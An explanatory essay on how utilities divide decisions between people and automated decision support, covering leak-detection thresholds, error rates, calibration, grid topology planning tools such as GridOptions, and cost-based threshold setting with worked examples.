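# Human review in automated decision support for utilities

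## What these systems compute and what they leave open

Automated decision support for utilities is software that takes measurements from an electricity, gas or water network, estimates where something has gone wrong or soon will, and recommends a response. A utility is the company or public body that runs the network. An operator is the control-room worker, engineer or duty manager with authority to act on a recommendation or refuse it. Recommendations range from trivial ones, such as which valve to inspect this month, to grave ones, such as whether to cut power to a district before a windstorm that could bring down a line and start a fire.

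The software assigns a number to a pipe, a line or an action. It leaves open whether a 30% chance of a leak justifies closing a road, and whether the data lacked something that the local crew knows. Human review of these systems is largely about who settles those questions and how much time they have.

### From a sensor reading to a trench

This example of a suspected leak in a town's water main uses invented figures throughout. The utility divides the town into districts and meters the flow into each. Most customers use little water between two and four in the morning, so the flow should be low then. One Tuesday the night flow into one district rises from 6 to 8 litres per second and stays there. Acoustic loggers, which are microphones clamped to valves, pick up a steady hiss near Mill Lane. A model takes in these readings along with the age, material and repair history of each pipe section.

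The model uses these inputs to compute a score for each section, meant to be the probability that the section is leaking now. Mill Lane scores 0.62. The software then ranks the sections by score, and Mill Lane is third. The ranking isn't enough to decide whether to dig, because some section ranks first even in a week without leaks. The utility therefore sets a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software recommends that a crew dig.

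A duty manager then decides. She can accept the recommendation or override it, perhaps by sending a technician to listen at the valve first. She may know that a workshop on Mill Lane has just started a night shift, which would explain both the flow and the noise. Facts like this, which crews and operators know but the model's data lack, are called field knowledge. If the crew digs up the road, it finds a cracked joint or a dry trench and reports this field result to the utility. A good decision record includes the inputs, the model version, the threshold, the recommendation, and the manager's decision and reasons.

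The utility learns about false alarms sooner than missed leaks. Crews dig mostly where the score was high, so they discover a false alarm the same day, when they find the trench dry. A leak under a section with a score of 0.2 can run for months before water reaches the surface, so an early count of missed leaks is only a lower bound.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the network has 1,000 sections, and that the utility eventually establishes that 40 of them were leaking in the week in question.

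| | Leak present | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig recommended | 30 | 20 (false alarms) | 50 |
| No recommendation | 10 (misses) | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of recommendations that prove correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The misses are the real leaks for which the software made no recommendation, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The overall share of correct answers is almost useless to a buyer when failures are rare. The software was right about 970 of 1,000 sections, or 97%, but software that never recommended digging would score 96%.

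Raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the recommendations to 20, 18 of them correct. Precision would rise to 90% and missed leaks from 10 to 22, with no change to the model. Which setting is better depends on the cost of digging where there is no leak and the cost of leaving a leak running, and the table includes neither.

A model may balance false alarms and misses well and still not be suitable for use. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to automate the sorting of outage tickets at PJM, which operates the grid for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM staff read the tickets by hand to find the small minority that involve switching on new equipment, a slow and error-prone job. Of the algorithms the researchers tried, XGBoost gave the best trade-off between false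 alarms and misses, but PJM still kept the manual process. The ticket text needed heavy preparation that differed for each company submitting tickets, and those differences could have introduced bias between companies.

Calibration measures the scores behind the recommendations, whereas precision measures the recommendations themselves. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. In the leak example, if the 50 recommended sections have an average score of 0.6, crews should find about 30 leaks. If they find 15, the scores are too high, but the ranking could still be good, because halving every score doesn't change the order. A model that gives every section a 4% chance is exactly calibrated for that week but useless for deciding where to dig, because it ranks all sections equally.

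Checking calibration takes many field results. If 20 pipe sections each have a true 10% chance of leaking, independently of one another, there is about a one in eight chance that none of them leaks. A manager who digs up 20 sections rated at 10% and finds no leaks has therefore learned little about whether the rating is accurate. Few utilities dig at sections rated that low, so she is unlikely to have even that much evidence.

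### Chance and missing knowledge

Two pipes can both have a score of 10% for different reasons. The first is an iron main of a common type, and the utility has decades of records on thousands like it, about one in ten of which fail in a given year. The remaining uncertainty is mostly due to chance (aleatory), and further study of the records will not reduce it much. The second pipe was acquired with a neighbouring company's network, and its material and age are blank in the database. Its 10% is little more than the model's average estimate. This uncertainty comes from missing knowledge (epistemic), and a technician with a logger could remove much of it in a few nights. It is sensible to weigh the odds for the iron main and to inspect the inherited pipe, but an operator who sees only "10%" on the screen cannot tell the two cases apart.

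The boundary between chance and missing information can move, because a new sensor can show that what looked like chance was something the utility had not measured. For an operator, the practical question is whether anyone could find out more before the decision is due.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large customers with flexible demand. Each day ERCOT trains seven kinds of model on the previous 240 hours of data and averages their outputs to produce the forecast. Wide disagreement among the models is a rough sign of missing knowledge, but the average doesn't show it. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because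 all seven are trained on the same ten days. If those days were mild, all seven could give similar but wrong forecasts for a cold front. ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

Forecast error also varies by the hour. In what ERCOT calls a typical week, the hour-ahead forecast for large flexible customers was off by 6.6% on average, but by 16% (about 450 megawatts) between 4 and 7 p.m. The battery forecast was more accurate in those hours than over the whole week. These figures don't show how much of the evening error is due to chance, but an operator who knew only the weekly average would still trust the customer forecast too much in the evening.

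Sometimes a model lacks relevant information because conditions have changed. Walter and colleagues report that weekday peak load in PJM's territory fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, as pandemic restrictions altered how people used electricity. Even a model that had been well calibrated for years had no data from comparable conditions.

### How much time there is to review

Whether the operator can find out more depends first on how much time there is. Planning decisions, such as which pipes or power lines to replace over the coming years, allow weeks or months. Reviewers can send someone to look at the asset, compare the ranking with repair records and rerun the model under other assumptions. They can review the model itself as well as single items on its list. Even so, a plan can be too large for them to review fully. Picault and Goubet (2026) note in *Orchestrating Power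 Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that the ten-year network plan of RTE, the French transmission operator, combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption.

Decisions made hours ahead deal with problems such as tomorrow's storm or congestion, which occurs when the expected flow on a line exceeds what the line can safely carry. The operator has time to compare a second forecast, call a power station or a field crew, and prepare a fallback, but not to inspect several hundred assets before the storm arrives.

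In real time, an operator may have a minute or less to review an instruction to a generator. She can refuse one that looks absurd, but she has no time to examine the reasons for it. Most of the substantive review therefore has to happen earlier, when engineers choose thresholds and operating limits, or afterwards, when someone goes through the decision records. The term "human review" covers all of these stages, even though the amount of checking differs greatly between them.

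Human review is harder over shorter time horizons, as an episode at PJM shows. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers in advance because further failures could have cascaded. PJM's tools and procedures suit the usual problem of one possible failure and one overloaded element. That day, 16 transmission lines or other elements were out of service, and PJM had to guard against 10 possible further failures and manage several constraints at once. Researchers later devised a method that computes how much load to cut to relieve all the constraints together and generates alternative sets of local feeders to switch off. The tests succeeded, but an internal discussion at PJM still concluded that an operator would have to verify any such plan before it went out. An operator could plausibly check that the total looks reasonable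 and that no hospital sits on a listed feeder, but could not realistically recompute the optimum by hand, so the verification would be only partial.

### Four stages, automated separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels, so classifying a whole system as automated or manual can be too coarse.

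In the leak case, the degree of automation varies by stage. Meters and loggers collect the data automatically, and the model analyzes it. The software recommends an action, the manager decides, and a crew with a mechanical digger carries out the decision. Another utility might send technicians to listen at valves by night and type their readings into the same model, so that data collection is manual but analysis is still automatic. A third might let the software close a valve remotely when a main bursts.

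Researchers often describe the later stages with a ten-point scale, which the review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* sets out. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the machine decides and acts alone. At level 4 the machine suggests an option, and the human is free to choose another. At level 6 the machine acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The difference between levels 4 and 6 is important in a control room, because an operator who is busy with another alarm and does nothing leaves the decision open at level 4 but approves the action at level 6.

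Strong automation in the early stages has little value if nobody has worked out the later ones. After a member defaulted in PJM's market for financial transmission rights (contracts that hedge the cost of congestion), PJM built software to flag unusual bids. The software found bids that differed from the rest, but a difference did not imply bad intent. PJM also had no procedure for following up on flagged bids and relied on volunteers to watch the dashboards. Another PJM project detected anomalies in local load as a storm crossed the territory. The results were striking to look at but gave operators no guidance on how to respond, and PJM discontinued the project.

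Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and they made the effect on human performance their main test of a design. A manager who once judged noises in pipes now judges a list, which takes a different skill. Researchers dispute how far the model can predict such effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this kind may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that the models' predictions often differ from what is observed. The four stages seem safest as a vocabulary for stating who does what, but how well people do their part needs to be measured.

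### What utilities use now

AI adoption is widespread among utilities, but it is hard to judge how much they use it. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports on the consultancy's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All of the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. These figures are an upper limit on actual use because they count small trials together with daily service. The most mature applications were asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, while planning and system design were less mature.

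In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered utilities to list their uses of AI. Utility Dive's article on the order, *AI in the Power Sector*, mentions that the New York Power Authority analyzes drone data to manage vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told the outlet that it uses AI to spot equipment problems early and to improve inspections and mapping. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says utilities also use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use.

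These systems mostly acquire and analyze data. ERCOT lists only two machine-learning tools in service, both for forecasting. In August 2025, it still relied on hand-written rules to detect errors in market prices, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement was in development.

Language models are starting to be used in the third stage. Picault and Goubet of RTE connected one to the company's grid simulator through 34 tools. An engineer can ask in plain words, for instance, what happens to a test grid if a particular line disconnects. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, and the engineer validates the plan. Other agents then run the simulations and summarise the results, and the system asks the engineer for approval again whenever the study enters a new round of actions. The simulator still does the physics calculations, while the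 language model selects what to simulate and what to report. An error by the language model would therefore more likely be a wrong scenario or an incomplete summary than a wrong power flow.

Full results are too large for a language model to take in at once, so the software first filters out limit violations it classes as non-binding. An engineer who reads only the summary will not see those violations. The details remain available on request, and the software can export a script that lets someone else repeat the study.

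Picault and Goubet want humans to explicitly validate critical actions and say that agents should assist experts, not replace them. They also want access to depend on role, so that staff who operate the grid cannot use the planners' tools for changing its structure. Nobody has yet measured whether these design requirements work. In preliminary tests on standard test grids and on RTE's full-size networks, the agent completed a multi-step study of single failures, but the paper gives no success rate and leaves benchmarking for later. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found that inadequate human oversight of agents was a recurring gap in power systems and the three other engineering fields they surveyed. They point out that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step, unlike errors in a one-off forecast. ERCOT likewise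 regards language models as promising support if experts oversee them, and its paper mentions using them to recommend emergency load shedding only as a future possibility.

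## Which judgements stay with people

Software that can recommend emergency load shedding could also order it, so a utility has to decide where automation should stop. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide work between people and software in power grids, railways and air traffic control. In the most cautious, software gathers information and may suggest options, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act, and each needs to know what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, software performs whole tasks by itself, while the operator combines those tasks and takes more detailed control when something fails. The researchers conclude that no single division of work suits every industry or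 situation, which leaves a utility to choose one for each kind of decision.

### Five tests

A judgement is a good candidate for a person under these conditions:

1. It weighs harms to different people. Extra digging disturbs the residents of one street, while a leak left running wastes water that every customer pays for. No measurement settles how much of one harm is worth how much of the other.
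2. It depends on facts outside the data, such as the new night shift at the workshop on Mill Lane.
3. It is hard to reverse. An operator can often reclose a switch within minutes, but nobody can give a household back the heating it lost in a cold spell.
4. It needs legal authority. Only certain people may close a public road or order a power station to reduce output.
5. There is time to think. Nobody can weigh anything in a tenth of a second.

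Conflicting harms, missing facts, irreversibility and legal authority are all reasons to make a person answerable for a judgement. The time test instead determines whether that person can make the judgement when the case arises or has to make it beforehand by setting a rule.

An article by RAND, a US research organisation, describes how an automated system could fail the test about harms. Software that maximises grid performance might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes. RAND presents this as a possibility, not an observed case, and a human planner pursuing the same objective could do the same. Someone still has to notice that the objective leaves out the people in those homes, because nothing in the objective would make the software flag the omission.

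The table applies the tests to eight decisions. The entries are judgements about a typical utility, and local law or equipment would change some of them.

| Decision | Harms to different people | Facts outside the data | Hard to reverse | Legal authority | Time to think | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch an excavation | Some | Often | Partly | Often, for roadworks | Hours or days | Duty manager, dig by dig |
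| Reorder a maintenance list | Yes, if one area always comes last | Often | No, until something fails | Rarely | Weeks | Software ranks, an engineer reviews |
| Switch a line or change a substation's layout for tomorrow | Usually few | Often | Rarely | Yes | Hours | Operator, from computed plans |
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | Usually few | Rarely | Rarely | Granted in advance | None | Automatic relay, set by engineers |
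| Order a power station to cut output | Some, mostly financial | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Minutes to hours | Operator |
| Cut customers off | Severe | Often | Yes | Yes | Hours before a storm, seconds in a collapse | Senior manager, or relays following an approved plan |
| Change a threshold | Yes, across many cases | Often | Setting no, effects yes | Internal approval | Weeks | Named manager |
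| Release a model | Yes, across many cases | Often | Release no, effects yes | Internal approval | Weeks | Named manager, after tests |

Threshold changes and model releases affect far more people than a single dig does, even though they look like technical work. In the leak example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spared crews 18 digs that would have found no leak, but left 12 more leaks undetected. Nobody considered those 30 cases individually, so whoever raised the threshold in effect decided all of them.

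A maintenance list raises a similar problem. Swapping two pipes on the list hardly matters, and an engineer can swap them back next week. But if the ranking puts the same district near the bottom every year, its residents get more bursts than their neighbours. An engineer who checks one pipe at a time would never see that, so the review also has to cover how districts rank over several years.

### An overload missing from the forecast

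Some of these judgements are easier to picture with an example from a control room. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators over two half-shifts at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. During the visit, the loading on one connection rose to 110% of its limit and later to 120%, a problem the forecast had not shown.

The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the connection enough. Asking producers to reduce their output would take too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This ended the overload but left the grid without enough spare capacity to withstand the failure of another element. He then arranged for two producers to cut output as a longer-term solution. He also searched several systems for the cause and found that a plant with a declared output of zero was generating 70 megawatts.

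The forecast lacked this fact, but software could have found it by continuously comparing the declared output with the measured output, both of which were in TenneT's systems. Koster suggests automating that check. The case therefore doesn't prove that operators know things software can't, and this part of the work could well move to a computer.

There is a stronger case for having a person decide whether to give up the spare capacity. The operator accepted a smaller chance of a wider failure, which might have affected different customers, to relieve an overload that was already happening. He could use a simulation to predict how each option would change the flows, but not to decide which risk to accept. This was one incident in one control room, so it doesn't show how often operators face such a choice or how well they make it.

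Authority also varied with the state of the grid. When a problem is developing, TenneT's operators ask producers to reduce output and can pay those who refuse. In an emergency, operators can instruct producers to do so without their consent. Even a routine switching action requires coordination with staff on site, because someone may be working near the equipment. A model with no record of that person could recommend an electrically sound action that would put them in danger.

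### How GridOptions leaves a choice

The operator in that incident had time to test only two reroutings. TenneT's GridOptions tool moves the search for reroutings to the evening before, when operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload any lines.

The tool reduces the load on power lines by changing how substations connect them. Inside a substation, lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrical points, which reroutes power through the surrounding grid. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, but *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that grid companies hardly use the method, because the right layout for a given situation is hard to find.

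*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the first version of the tool searches part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The software first calculates the flows for every permitted layout in every hour, including what would happen after a single failure. It keeps layouts that stay within limits for long stretches and links them into plans for the whole day. Since this produces too many plans for anyone to read, it groups similar ones and picks about 20 to 30 representatives. A more detailed simulator, which TenneT already uses in operations, then recalculates the flows for those plans.

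Operators see the plans in a table and can open any plan to inspect the flows hour by hour. They make the final choice, partly because they may have information that was not available during the computation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues place the tool in their most cautious arrangement. They also distinguish it from software that offers one recommendation to accept or reject, because it gives the operator evidence for and against several options. They expect this to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software, but they report no measurements of either.

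Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also report a significant improvement over the plans that operators often consider. Most of the researchers work at TenneT, and they leave the detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article, so these figures are best read as the developers' early results.

### Four objectives and no single score

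Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, developed a new way to search for such plans. They compare 24-hour plans on four objectives that TenneT identified during its work on GridOptions. A lower value is better on each:

- Worst line loading after one failure. The software imagines each single failure in each hour and divides the resulting flow on every line by that line's limit. The plan's value is the highest percentage found anywhere in the day. Above 100%, one failure would overload a line.
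- Topological depth. This is the largest number of extra busbars that open couplers create at any time in the day. More splits make the grid more complex to operate.
- Number of switching actions. The researchers count how many times the layout changes during the day. Each change wears the equipment and carries a small risk of a fault or a mistake. Reconfiguring three substations at the same hour counts as one change.
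- Time away from the reference layout. The reference layout has every coupler closed, and operators often prefer it. The value is the number of hours spent in any other layout.

One plan beats another if it is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan beats form the Pareto front. The software can discard the rest without making a contestable judgement about priorities, provided the four objectives include everything that matters.

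The following three plans use invented numbers.

| Plan | Worst loading after one failure | Depth | Switching actions | Hours away from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| B | 97% | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| C | 108% | 1 | 2 | 9 |

None of these plans is better than another on every measure. A has the largest safety margin on its lines but requires five changes and the most complicated layout. B needs only one change but stays just within the limits. C keeps the grid close to its usual state, but a single failure would overload a line. The table shows operators the trade-offs of each plan.

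The software could instead add everything into one penalty and recommend the plan with the lowest total. It adds 1 point for each percentage point of loading, 4 for each level of depth, 2 for each switching action and 0.5 for each hour away from the reference layout. The totals are 116 for A, 117 for B and 120.5 for C, so it recommends A. If the penalty for a switching action rises from 2 points to 3, it recommends B, with 118 against 121 for A and 122.5 for C. If that penalty stays at 2 and the penalty for an hour away rises from 0.5 to 1, it recommends C, which fails the security check, with 125 against 127 for B and 128 for A.

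Each of the three recommendations follows correctly from its weights. An operator who sees only "recommended plan: C" can't tell that someone's view about the reference layout outweighed the overload. The designer could prevent this result by ruling out any plan above 100%. The choice between A and B would still depend on how much a switching action matters compared with spare capacity, and the designer would have decided that months earlier.

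Weighted scores can also hide a useful plan. Suppose three other invented plans are compared on only two objectives. X has a loading of 80% with five switching actions, Y has 100% with one, and Z has 92% with four. No plan is better than another on both objectives. Z has a lower penalty than X only if each switching action adds more than 12 points, and a lower penalty than Y only if each adds less than about 2.7. No weight meets both conditions, so Z never scores best, yet operators with enough staff for only four switching actions might well prefer it.

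The first version of GridOptions uses weighted scores internally. It draws many random sets of weights and finds several of the best plans for each set, so no single weighting determines the result. The people who design the search still decide which objectives count, how to group similar plans and which plans to show from each group. None of the four objectives measures cost or the probability that customers lose supply, so an operator can't easily use the table to compare plans on either.

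### What one Dutch day looked like

Groeneveld and colleagues tested their method on one highly congested day on part of TenneT's grid. In the reference layout, the worst loading after one failure was 144%. Their algorithm found every unbeaten plan among the permitted layouts, up to fixed limits on depth and switching. There were about 164 million such plans, but many scored the same, so there were 83 distinct combinations of the four values.

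One plan cut the worst loading to about 80%, with a depth of three and five switching actions. Other plans stayed below 100% with a single switching action or a depth of two. Every plan that stayed below 100% spent the whole day away from the reference layout, so an operator who insisted on returning to it for an hour would have had to risk an overload.

The researchers describe this as separating feasibility from preference. Operators can first find the plans that avoid overloads, then choose among them according to how much switching and complexity they will accept. A computer is better at the first task because nobody could check millions of plans by hand, but the second has no single correct answer.

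The operator can choose only from the plans the search finds. The researchers also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters plans and keeps the better ones. It found 9 of the 83 combinations, and none of its plans stayed below 100%. An operator choosing from that list would have seen real trade-offs but wrongly concluded that every available plan risked an overload.

The exact method also has limits. Groeneveld and colleagues used a simplified calculation of power flows and treated the forecasts as certain. A value below 100% does not rule out voltage problems or instability. The method depends on the forecast it receives, so its results would also have been misleading when the plant declared zero output but generated 70 megawatts.

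Viebahn and colleagues found that offering a new set of plans every day could overload operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which TenneT would revise perhaps once a month after evaluating new plans with its operators. The software still recalculated the flows each day. Operators gave up some potentially better plans for options they understood, and much of the judgement moved from the daily choice to the monthly revision.

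### Deciding the case or setting the rule

There is a good case for taking people out of many individual decisions. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. This often takes about a tenth of a second. Requiring human approval would make the grid more dangerous, because the fault would damage equipment or spread while the operator was still reading the alarm.

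The same physical action, such as switching a line, can require different levels of automation depending on how quickly the decision must be made. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distinguishes layout changes in a steady grid from those made in the unstable period just after a disturbance. Reconfiguring a substation for tomorrow is an example of the first kind, and an operator can compare plans for it. Deliberately splitting a failing grid into islands to keep parts of it running is an example of the second.

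Fixed rules are also more consistent than people. Two duty managers may see the same readings from Mill Lane and decide differently because one of them dug a dry trench the day before. Their customers then receive different treatment for no good reason. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same readings at any hour, and engineers can test it on last year's cases before anyone relies on it. People also miss errors when they review recommendations, so adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily make a decision safer.

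These arguments are convincing about individual cases, but they don't settle who sets the rule. An engineer has to choose how much current trips the relay and how long it waits. If the setting is too sensitive, the relay may disconnect a healthy line when a large motor starts and leave customers without power. A slow setting exposes equipment, and possibly workers, to a fault for longer. The engineer has the authority to weigh these harms to different people and has weeks to do it, so a person still makes the judgement before the relay acts automatically during a fault.

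Cutting customers off works in much the same way. When the grid is collapsing, relays may have only seconds to disconnect whole districts. People can decide years ahead which feeders to disconnect first, whether to exempt hospitals and how to avoid always choosing the same neighbourhood. Before a forecast windstorm, a manager also has hours to consider the particular case, including what has changed since the plan was written.

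Because a rule is consistent, any mistake in it recurs every time it is applied. It also can't account for facts that its designers never considered. Rules therefore suit decisions that are frequent, similar and fast, while individual judgement is more valuable when cases are rare or unusual and there is time to investigate. A rule needs stated limits so that unfamiliar cases go to a person. It also needs an owner who reviews its results and can change it.

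### When many companies optimise at once

The decisions discussed so far each belonged to one utility, but a rule that works well for one company could still cause trouble when its neighbours adopt similar software. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this at RAND with a simulated electricity system in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The paper's "operators" are companies that generate power and companies that manage demand for consumers, and the model doesn't include control rooms.

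Each company pursues its own payoff, and all of them incur a penalty when supply and demand don't match. At each step, the simulation picks one company at random and lets it change its output or consumption, unless a simulated communication failure has cut it off. The company usually chooses the action with the highest payoff but occasionally picks a worse one. The researchers track a total score for the whole system.

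They tested four possible advantages of AI for a company, one at a time: considering more options, acting more often, losing contact less often, and choosing the best action more reliably. For each advantage, they varied the number of adopters from one to about a dozen of each type of company. They ran every setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

Only the wider range of options caused the problem. Companies with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only those close to their current one. With three adopters of each type, the system quickly reached its best score and stayed fairly stable. From six of each type upwards, a growing number of runs slid towards a much worse state. A company with every option open occasionally made a large mistake, and the next company often couldn't make a big enough correction. Companies restricted to small steps also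 made mistakes, but others could easily compensate.

When the researchers also restricted the AI companies to small steps, the decline disappeared, but the system settled at a lower score than it had averaged with only a few unrestricted adopters.

RAND's article about the study says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators with AI, but the model does not simulate this confusion. The companies without AI steadied the system because the researchers had limited them to small steps, not because of human insight. The simulation therefore supports limiting the size of automated moves more directly than it supports human oversight, which the paper recommends but does not test.

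The evidence is also preliminary. It comes from a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. Their version could end up in the same poor state before they added any difference between companies with and without AI. The simulation has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the researchers warn that other algorithms may behave differently.

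The result applies to control rooms only by analogy, but the analogy is reasonable. Koster notes that rerouting power at 150 kilovolts can affect congestion on the 380-kilovolt network, which TenneT runs from separate control rooms. If two rooms each choose a plan that looks good on their own objectives, the plans together could overload a line between them, and neither room's table would show it. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to move several companies at once might recover from a bad state that no company could escape by acting alone. Control rooms could start more simply by agreeing how large a change either may make without calling the other, and by naming the person who decides when their plans conflict.

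## Setting the acceptable rate of false alarms

Whoever sets a threshold decides how many needless actions the utility will accept to avoid one miss. In the leak example, a higher threshold meant fewer dry trenches but more missed leaks. A manager who can estimate the cost of a dry trench and the cost of a missed leak can calculate where the threshold should be.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a pipe section has a probability p of leaking, and the manager can dig now or leave it alone. The costs below are invented and could be in any currency.

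| | Leak present | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 6,000 (trench and repair) | 4,000 (trench only) |
| Leave alone | 42,000 (lost water, road damage, emergency repair) | 0 |

The cost of needless action, C_FA, is the 4,000 the utility spends digging a trench where there is no leak. The net loss from failing to act, C_miss, is 36,000, because a neglected leak costs 42,000 but an early repair would have cost 6,000. A manager who used 42,000 instead would ignore the cost of the early repair and set the threshold slightly too low.

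Digging wastes C_FA if the pipe is sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. Leaving the pipe alone loses C_miss if it leaks, which has a probability of p. Digging is therefore cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The break-even probability of a leak is 4,000 / 40,000, or 10%. At that probability, ten digs produce on average nine dry trenches, which cost 36,000 in total, and one early repair, which saves 36,000. The ratio of C_miss to C_FA, in this case nine, is the largest number of false alarms worth accepting for each leak found.

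The formula depends on several assumptions. The scores have to be calibrated, because if only 5% of the pipes rated at 10% are leaking, the utility loses money by digging them up. Both costs have to be measured on the same scale and be roughly the same for every pipe, so a main under a hospital entrance needs its own calculation. The utility has to care only about average cost, so that one loss of 10 million counts the same as a thousand losses of 10,000. One decision must not affect the costs or probabilities of the others. The only options have to be digging now and doing nothing.

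### Ten thousand pipe sections

Suppose a utility has 10,000 pipe sections, 100 of which are leaking. Its detector flags 90% of the leaking sections and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Leak present | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The precision is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%, so about 85% of the alarms are false. The detector flags 5% of sound pipes, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure as the false alarm rate. Anyone who agrees to an "acceptable rate of false alarms" should first ask which of these two rates it refers to.

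The precision is low because of the base rate, which is the share of all pipes that are leaking. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 sound pipes for every leaking one, so even a 5% false alarm rate leads to many unnecessary trenches. If 10% of the pipes were leaking, the same detector would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, a precision of 67%. In a supplier's trial where half the pipes leaked, its precision would be about 95%. A buyer therefore can't assume that the precision from a trial will hold on a network with a different base rate.

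Whether 15.4% is good enough depends on the costs. With a C_FA of 4,000 and a C_miss of 36,000, the break-even point is 10%, so digging up the whole batch pays. The 495 dry trenches cost 1.98 million and the 90 early repairs save 3.24 million, for a net gain of 1.26 million. If C_miss is only 16,000, perhaps because water is cheap and the soil drains well, the break-even point rises to 20%. Digging up the same batch then loses 540,000, because the repairs save only 1.44 million.

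Even when digging the whole batch saves money, the utility can usually save more by using individual scores to choose which sections to dig. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring sections contain 70 of the leaks, and the other 385 contain 20. Precision is 35% in the first group and about 5% in the second. With the higher C_miss of 36,000, digging only the first group gains 2 million, and adding the second group reduces the gain to 1.26 million. With the lower C_miss, digging only the first group still gains 600,000, although digging the whole batch loses money.

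A cheap inspection can change the result more than a better threshold. Suppose a technician can listen for leaks at each flagged section at a cost of 200 per visit, and recognises 80 of the 90 leaks but mistakes 45 sound pipes for leaks. The visits cost 117,000 and digging up the 45 sound pipes costs 180,000. At the lower C_miss, the 80 repairs save 1.28 million, so the batch gains 983,000, whereas it would have lost 540,000 without the visits. The alarm threshold should then determine when to send a technician, with a separate, higher threshold for sending a digger.

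### Cost ratios that nobody wrote down

A utility that never states its costs still applies some ratio between them. For example, Scariolo (2026), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical–Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support*, forecast soil moisture at a station in southern Italy and compared rules for when to water. One rule called for water when the forecast fell below a set level, and a more cautious rule did so when the lower end of a 90% prediction interval fell below it.

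In the difficult cases, where the soil was drying and close to the limit, the cautious rule raised the share of dry spells detected in advance from 90.5% to 100%. Precision fell from 97.5% to 95%, and a rough measure of water use rose by 3.7%. The rule doesn't specify the harm from a missed dry spell or from needless watering, so it can't show whether this seemingly favourable trade-off is worthwhile. If 5% of outcomes fell below the interval, acting at its lower end would imply that a miss is 19 times as bad as needless watering, but Scariolo cautions that the interval doesn't correspond to an exact probability. The test also covered a single station and involved no actual irrigation, so it is better as an illustration of the trade-off than as a prediction of its size.

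This backward calculation is useful for any existing threshold. If a leakage team digs at scores above 0.5, and the scores are calibrated, the team is treating a missed leak as no worse than a dig that finds no leak. The team's manager may disagree with that assumption once it is made explicit.

### What the formula leaves out

If 200 sections are worth digging up but crews can reach only 60 this month, the sixtieth section in the ranking sets the effective threshold. The manager should then rank sections by expected saving, p × C_miss − (1 − p) × C_FA, instead of by probability. A section with a 30% chance of a leak that would cost 100,000 then ranks above one with a 60% chance of a leak that would cost 20,000. The 140 profitable digs left undone may also justify hiring another crew.

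A dig and a leak also burden different people. Adding these burdens together treats a large one on a few people as equal to a tiny one on many. It is better to reduce a large burden where possible, through compensation or practical help, than to hide it in an average.

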